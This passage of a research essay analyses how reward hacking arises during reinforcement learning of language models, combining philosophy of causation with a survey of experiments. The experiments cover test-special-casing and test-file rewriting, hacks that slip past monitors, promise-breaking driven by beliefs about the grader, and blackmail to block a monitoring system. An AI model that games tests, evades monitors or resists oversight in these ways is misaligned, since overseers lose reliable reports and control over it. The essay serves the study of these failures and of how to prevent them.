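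The policy may have sampled the hack in a rare random draw, or earlier training may have made the hack more likely, for example by rewarding honest programs that happened to use many if-statements. Changing the weight of the hack cannot distinguish these cases, because the history up to and including the episode stays fixed.

Chance can also determine which solution a policy learns when the solutions are not especially rare. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but can always earn the reward by hacking. From some starting points, the average update leads to honest solutions first, but some simulated runs from those same points sample the hack early and learn it.

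Biologists disagree about whether natural selection can explain why a particular organism has the trait it does. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* describes the view that it cannot, and that selection can explain only which traits exist in a population and how common they are. The corresponding view of training would be that reinforcement explains why half of all rollouts are hacks, but not why a particular rollout is one. This seems less convincing for rollouts than for organisms. The same prompt and random numbers might have produced an honest program under an earlier policy, so past reinforcement can help explain a particular later hack. It cannot explain the first hack in this way, because there was no earlier hack to reinforce.

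### Substitute episodes

Suppose the policy writes its first special-casing program in round 10, and would have found the same trick in round 11 if the earlier program had been given no weight in training. Removing that program then delays hacking by only about a round. The effect of a delay depends on when training stops. The nudge of 0.1 above, equivalent to 95 rounds, makes a difference of 48.9 points in a run of 1,013 rounds but only about a ten-thousandth of a point in a run of 11,030.

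In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall quotes David Lewis on similar cases: "It is one thing to postpone an event, another to cancel it." In Lewis's example, a doctor who keeps a patient alive for four more minutes does not thereby cause the patient's death. By the same reasoning, the program in round 10 made the model acquire the disposition earlier but did not determine whether the model would acquire it.

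Sometimes an early episode affects which disposition the model acquires, as well as when. Geodesic proves that if two actions earn the same highest reward and one starts out more probable, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps growing under the average update. Suppose special-casing the tests and editing the test file always earn the same reward. An early success with special-casing may then determine which of the two habits the model ends up with. The episode would have little effect on the overall hack rate but a large effect on the rate of special-casing, so its importance depends on how specifically one describes the disposition.

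A substitute also creates a problem for the idea that causes are whatever makes a difference. On the theory in Lewis's *Causation* (1973), as Baltimore (2011) summarizes it, an event $e$ causally depends on an event $c$ if $e$ would not have occurred without $c$, and $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of such dependences leads from $c$ to $e$. The chain is meant to handle *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. If the first cause disables the backup early on, the effect may still depend on some intermediate event that itself depends on the first cause.

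Hall shows that the chain fails when the backup stays active until the end. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. The breaking also doesn't depend on any point in her rock's flight, because Billy's rock was on its way throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of the theory.

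On-policy training often resembles the case of Suzy and Billy. The policy keeps sampling, so if any one hack had been given no weight in training, another would soon have replaced it. As with near copies in a fixed dataset, each hack may have a total effect close to zero by the end of a long run, even though together the hacks taught the model to hack.

One repair that Hall considers counts an event as a cause if the effect depends on it, or would have depended on it had certain other events not occurred. To test for this, a developer could fork the run into branches with and without the first hack, using the same random numbers in both. Hacks that appear in both branches are possible substitutes for the first, since the policy wrote them either way. The developer could give those hacks zero weight in both branches and check whether the final hack rate then depends on the first hack. With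 language models, this would work only until the two branches' answers diverge.

### A behaviour that was already likely

Some behaviours are common before reinforcement learning begins. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, argue that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that models learned in pretraining. If a model already hacks in 20 percent of its attempts before the run's first rollout, the direct and mediated effects of an episode in the run do not explain where the hacking came from.

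The mediated share does not even indicate how much the run contributed. If the hack rate rises from 20 to 80 percent in the amplification model, an early nudge has a multiplier of 1, since $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \times 0.8$. Its mediated share is therefore zero, although training on rollouts produced the entire 60-point rise. If the rate rises from 30 to 90 percent, the multiplier is 0.43 and the mediated share is −133 percent. In both cases, later rollouts supplied nearly all of the training signal.

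A behaviour's starting probability does not determine how common it is after training either. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning that aims explicitly at reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. A behaviour may be available because of pretraining but become common because of the choice of tasks and rewards.

### From a large share to an origin

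The tempting argument has three premises:

1. Most of an early episode's effect on the disposition passes through later rollouts.
2. If so, later rollouts account for most of the disposition.
3. A disposition originates in whatever accounts for most of it.

It would follow that the disposition originates in later rollouts.

An experiment can establish the first premise, but only for a particular stopping point, treatment and replay rule. In the amplification model, the premise is true if the run stops at 50 percent but false if the same run continues to 99.9 percent. Few people would say that a habit's origin changes because training went on longer.

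The argument fails at its second premise, which moves from a share of one episode's effect to a share of the whole disposition. Suppose the final hack rate is 60 percent and would have been 59 percent without the episode. If 95 percent of that 1-point effect is mediated, the mediated path accounts for 0.95 of the 60 points, and the measurement does not show where the other 59 came from. Measuring every episode in the run doesn't solve this, because the total effects overlap. The mediated effect also compares the later rollouts that followed the episode with those that would have followed without it, so it leaves out anything the two sets have in common, however much the model learned from it.

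A defender could drop the second premise and argue directly from the training signal that later rollouts contain most of the rewarded hacks and their gradients produced most of the disposition. This is often true, and it is a reasonable meaning of "origin". But the evidence for it is the sum of direct effects along the run, which could be just as large if every hack had been independent of the early episode.

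Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation helps explain why the argument still seems attractive. *Dependence* means that one event would not have occurred without another, while *production* means that one event helps to bring about another. Suzy's throw produces the breaking of the bottle, although the breaking doesn't depend on it. Later hacks help to produce the disposition, since each one moves the parameters towards it. But Hall takes production to be transitive, so if an early hack helped to produce the later ones, it also helped to produce the disposition. Production therefore gives no reason to locate the origin in the later rollouts alone.

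An effect can also depend on an event that did not produce it. In Hall's example of *double prevention*, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot down Suzy's bomber, and Suzy, unaware of the fight, completes her mission. A training episode can work the same way. Suppose a monitor penalizes hacks when the model admits in a comment that its program special-cases the tests, and an honest episode happens to teach the model to leave out comments. The monitor then misses hacks that it would have penalized, and the hack rate rises. The honest episode has a large effect, nearly all of it rollout-mediated, but it neither contained a hack nor reinforced one. It would be strange to call this episode the origin of the hacking, even if the model would not have learned to hack without it.

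One might object that dependence without production is not causation. Hall concedes that intuitions about double prevention vary, and offers the grouping of causal principles under the two concepts only as a working hypothesis. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that no existing account completely reduces causation to something else, though several help to distinguish useful notions such as total, direct and actual causes. The measurements do not depend on settling this dispute, because a total effect is well defined whether or not one calls the episode a cause.

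Which notion to use depends on the purpose. Hall argues that decisions should rest on dependence, because someone choosing between actions needs to know how the outcome would differ. A developer who wants to prevent hacking in the next run should therefore ask what would happen if the tests were stricter or the filter caught more hacks. Deleting the first hack will achieve little if many other hacks could take its place, even if it did start the chain in the recorded run. Someone reconstructing how a particular model came to hack is asking about production, or what led up to the hacking, so the first hack belongs in that account.

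## What experiments show about the origin of reward hacking

Experiments on reward hacking in language models usually change a whole dataset, prompt or reward rule. None of the experiments described here changes the weight of a single episode or fully exchanges rollouts between two reinforcement learning runs. They still give partial evidence about both direct and rollout-mediated effects, because some leave rollouts out and others add them back.

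### Training on fixed records of hacks

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce texts that someone has already collected, so every effect of a training example is direct.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on solutions to simple Python problems. Each prompt showed one test, and each solution hard-coded the value that the test expected. The trained model also hacked new problems, passing the visible test but failing hidden ones. The direct path is therefore enough to teach hacking when the data are full of hacks.

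Training on the same solutions can also produce much less hacking. Wichers and colleagues told the model in the training prompts to write code that works only on the test shown, and left this instruction out when they evaluated the model. They call this *inoculation prompting*. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training solution was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. Only the prompts differed, so the difference in results comes entirely from the updates, which means an episode's direct effect depends on the prompt as well as the answer.

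Instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to give better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This may be because the update has less to change when the prompt already makes a hack likely.

Inoculated models may still learn the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on insecure code under a prompt that described a malicious assistant. The models rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but readily did so when given the instruction "You are evil". If such models were then trained with reinforcement learning, prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could elicit the misbehaviour during rollouts, and reward might strengthen it.

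### A few hacks before reinforcement learning

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, combined fixed records with later rollouts. In their task, a model has to use given numbers to write an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can also earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the test. An exact check against the original problem identifies these hacks, and this check is never used in training.

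The records came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 records that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2 percent) were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never hacked after fine-tuning on this set, but after reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, it hacked in 96 percent of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning, the hack rate stayed near zero.

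Comparing the two runs gives the total effect of these 190 fixed records, which accounts for nearly all of the final hack rate. The hacking originated in the records in the sense that they made the difference between the runs. But reinforcement learning supplied most of the training signal, since fine-tuning alone left the hack rate close to zero.

It is tempting to add that the effect was almost entirely rollout-mediated. But the direct effect includes how a learner responds to later data, and these runs do not measure that. Two of the four combinations are missing:

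| | Rollouts from the run with the hacks | Rollouts from the run without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner fine-tuned with the hacks** | 96% | not measured |
| **Learner fine-tuned without them** | not measured | near 0% |

A learner fine-tuned without the hacks would probably still learn to rewrite tests from the other run's rollouts, because they contain so many rewarded examples. A learner fine-tuned with the hacks would probably stay mostly honest if it trained on rollouts with almost no hacks. If both guesses are right, the rollout-mediated path is larger than the direct one under either way of dividing the total effect. Two crossed runs would fill the two cells, although the first might be unstable because the learner would train on text it would almost never write.

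The effect of a hack also depended on the records around it. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 records in which they replaced some honest solutions with hacks. With 100 hacks in a set, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80 percent after reinforcement learning. The same model had stayed below 20 percent after fine-tuning on the original set, which held nearly twice as many hacks among almost eight times as many records. Adding up a fixed effect for each hack would not have predicted this difference.

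Susceptibility also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B kept a hack rate near zero even after fine-tuning on the original set, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack without any fine-tuning and reached a rate of about 60 percent. When it hacked, it always changed the problem, usually by shifting the target to a number it could reach, while the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test. The fixed records may have determined which hack the 7-billion-parameter model learned, but the difference in size could also explain why the two models hacked differently.

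### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Hacking can also emerge during reinforcement learning and change behaviour in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* replicated a 2025 study by Anthropic in an open setting. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a system prompt that contained hints about possible hacks. It then measured misalignment with a score that included whether the model would use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system.

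Misalignment rose when models began to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to. This comparison is not randomized, because the experimenters did not assign which models hacked. That depended on chance during the run. Misalignment also stayed low in a further set of runs where the experimenters closed the loopholes, which is stronger evidence that hacking caused the misalignment. This control still does not separate direct from rollout-mediated effects, because closing a loophole changes the reward for every hack, which changes both the updates and the later rollouts.

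The end of a run distinguishes training on hacks from merely sampling them. By then almost every answer was a successful hack, so the advantages within each group were close to zero and the model stopped learning. In models that had first been fine-tuned on documents approving of reward hacking, misalignment then stayed flat, even though the rollouts were full of hacks. A hack in a later rollout contributes to the rollout-mediated effect only if it changes an update.

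Other experiments found less spread from hacking to misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) also tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, consistently learned to hack but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests.

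Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic experiment that trained a version of Claude on the worst environments the company could find. The model hacked many graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on other alignment tests, unless it was told in the prompt that a grader would score its answer. An explanation of how hacking arises therefore need not explain broader misalignment, since a training episode could have a large effect on hacking and almost none on other misaligned behavior, such as blackmail.

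### Changing the prompt during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt can affect both the rollouts and the update. *Shallow Beliefs* began each problem with a prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, and kept it there both when the model wrote its answers and when it trained on them. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never hacked.

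The inoculation prompt may have changed what the model learned from each hack, or it may have led the model to write different answers from the first round onwards. *Shallow Beliefs* warns that such prompts can distort rollouts, for instance by speeding up hacking. One could isolate the effect on learning by training on the recorded answers from an ordinary run, with the inoculation prompt in place of the original one.

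Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment. They acknowledge that low misalignment rates and wide error bars make these results hard to interpret. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed, but the model also solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered.

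Wichers and colleagues propose a version in which the policy answers the ordinary prompt, and the algorithm then trains on that answer as if it were a response to a prompt that asks for a hack. Researchers call such a change of prompt between sampling and training *recontextualization*. In the first round, it changes the update but not the rollouts. The updated policy then generates the next answers, so from the second round onwards the rollouts differ too.

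This second change can be large. In the amplification model, if every update had half its effect, the hack rate would be about 0.2 percent by the time it would otherwise have reached 50 percent. If the learner instead trained on the original run's rollouts, with updates still halved, the rate would be about 3 percent. A successful trial of recontextualization would therefore not show how much of the benefit came from the updates alone.

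### Dropping and penalizing hacks

Dropping a hack from training resembles giving it zero weight or deleting it from its group, while penalizing it changes its reward. Developers normally repeat whichever measure they use in every round, so it is a long series of treatments, each with its own effect on later rollouts.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using a monitor to reduce hacking. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, where it could hack by redefining the function that runs the tests. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten. In monitored runs, hacking was less common when the monitor's penalty made up a larger part of the reward, with a correlation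 of −0.65. Dropping flagged programs, which gives a weaker signal than a penalty, did not reliably prevent hacking.

The size of the penalty matters because the policy gradient depends on relative reward. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Training therefore favours honest attempts, even though one hack in ten escapes detection.

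Real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of hack. Under GRPO, removing the reward from a flagged hack raises the advantage of any missed hack in its group. If the missed hacks share some feature, that feature should become more common in later rollouts. With a language model as the monitor, 29 percent of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored runs. Simulated monitors that made errors at random suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. These results show that monitoring changed the later rollouts, but not how much of the final hack rate that change explains.

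Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties for hacking on the model that had reached a hack rate of 96 percent. A correct answer earned 1, a failure 0, and a hack 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. Even the mildest penalty kept hacking below 20 percent. A hack that earns 0.75 can fall below the group average and receive a negative advantage when most answers in the group are correct, but it still receives a positive advantage when all the other answers fail.

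Both studies kept penalizing or dropping hacks until training ended, so neither shows what happens when only the first hacks lose their influence. New hacks might soon take their place. Khalifa and colleagues came closer to testing this when they removed 190 hacks from the fine-tuning data, because they did so only once and left the loophole open. No substitute took hold during the reinforcement learning that followed, at least in that model. Removing just one of the 190 might have made little difference, though.

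### Changes over the course of one run

Checkpoints from a single training run can show when a disposition grows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. It measured *reward-seeking*, or how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can seek reward in this sense without hacking, and can learn a particular hack without thinking about graders.

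One test used two copies of a checkpoint, each fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
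|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints trained on the same documents, so the earlier reinforcement learning had changed how the model responds to fixed data. Such a change would count towards the direct effect in a replay. But the documents are not rollouts, and the experiment does not show how the late checkpoint came to differ from the early one, because between the two the model went through many updates and sampled all the rollouts itself.

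The result also comes from one run of one model. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The growth in reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the tasks and graders in o3's run.

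Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to hack by editing test files. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5 the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. These comparisons estimate the effect of an entire training run, including both direct and rollout-mediated effects.

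Some researchers instead try to explain the change in a trait from one update to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated a policy and found that the covariance between the trait and the update closely reproduced the trait's observed course. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. The covariance explains a round's update given that round's rollouts, so finding an early episode's mediated effect would also require knowing how much the episode changed the covariance in each later round.

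### When hacking begins

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode problems, with more than 19 million rollouts. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. A higher initial hack rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. The learning rate, the problem order and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing.

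Chance also affected when reward hacking began. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times under each of eight recipes, where a recipe fixes the starting model, the settings and the order of the problems. They then randomly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average. That average includes a recipe with a difference of zero, presumably because most of its runs never reached the threshold and so were counted as starting at the final step. Since the ten runs shared a recipe, the differences must have come from the sampled answers and other random events in training.

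Sampling more answers per problem could make reward hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. But more answers also make each update less noisy, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the greater chance of finding a hack.

Problem difficulty also affects whether a model learns to hack. Wong and colleagues compared problems the model initially solved 20 percent of the time with easier ones it solved 49 percent of the time. Without monitoring, the model learned to hack in all runs on the hard set and in 60 percent of runs on the easy set, where hacking began about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems probably did more than delay hacking.

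One likely reason is that honest successes reduce a hack's advantage under GRPO. If all 16 programs in a group compile and one passes by hacking, the hack's advantage is 3.9 when no other program passes, 1.7 when three honest programs also pass, and 1.0 when seven do. More honest successes should therefore lead to fewer hacks in the next rollouts.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with *SimHack*, where hacking began earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. That order leaves the hard problems for later, when the model writes few honest solutions to compete with a hack. Changing the order affects both what the model learns from each answer and which answers it writes next, so these runs show only the combined effect.

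*SimHack* also includes a simulator that imitates the loop between sampling and updating. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in the corresponding logits since the start of training and $B_t$ is the sampled batch, the update without a smoothing term is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \big(1 + \eta_t A(B_t)\big) \odot \Delta_t + \eta_t\, b(B_t).$$

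Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The learned functions $A$ and $b$ describe how the batch amplifies existing changes and adds new ones, including changes on other problems. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset in the larger model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11 percent on average, less than half the error from using five real runs. With the simulator's help, they designed and selected four problem orders that delayed the onset in real training by 97 percent on average compared with four standard orders.

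The simulator can also rank problems by how much reinforcing a hack on one increases hacking on the others. One of the top three examples is a program that returns stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The ranking estimates an effect through the update, averaged over the hacks on a problem. Deng and colleagues don't report a training run that leaves out the top-ranked problems, which would test the estimate.

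Because the simulator samples a batch and updates the state in separate steps, one could feed it the batches from another simulated run. This would give all four combinations with almost no compute, for a single hack or for many. Deng and colleagues did not try this. The resulting predictions would need checking against real crossed runs, since the simulator was trained only on data from models that trained on their own rollouts.

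Repeated runs of one recipe all start from the same initial model, so they resemble a fork at step 0. None of the studies described here forks several runs from a checkpoint saved partway through training. Such forks could show when chance determines the onset. With several checkpoints from the same step of different runs, and several continuations of each, the variance of the onset divides into two parts:

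$$\text{Var}(\text{onset}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[\text{onset} \mid \text{checkpoint}]\big)}_{\text{settled before the fork}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(\text{onset} \mid \text{checkpoint})\big]}_{\text{still open}}.$$

If the settled part grew sharply in the rounds where the first rewarded hacks appeared, the episodes in those rounds would be good candidates for an exchange experiment.
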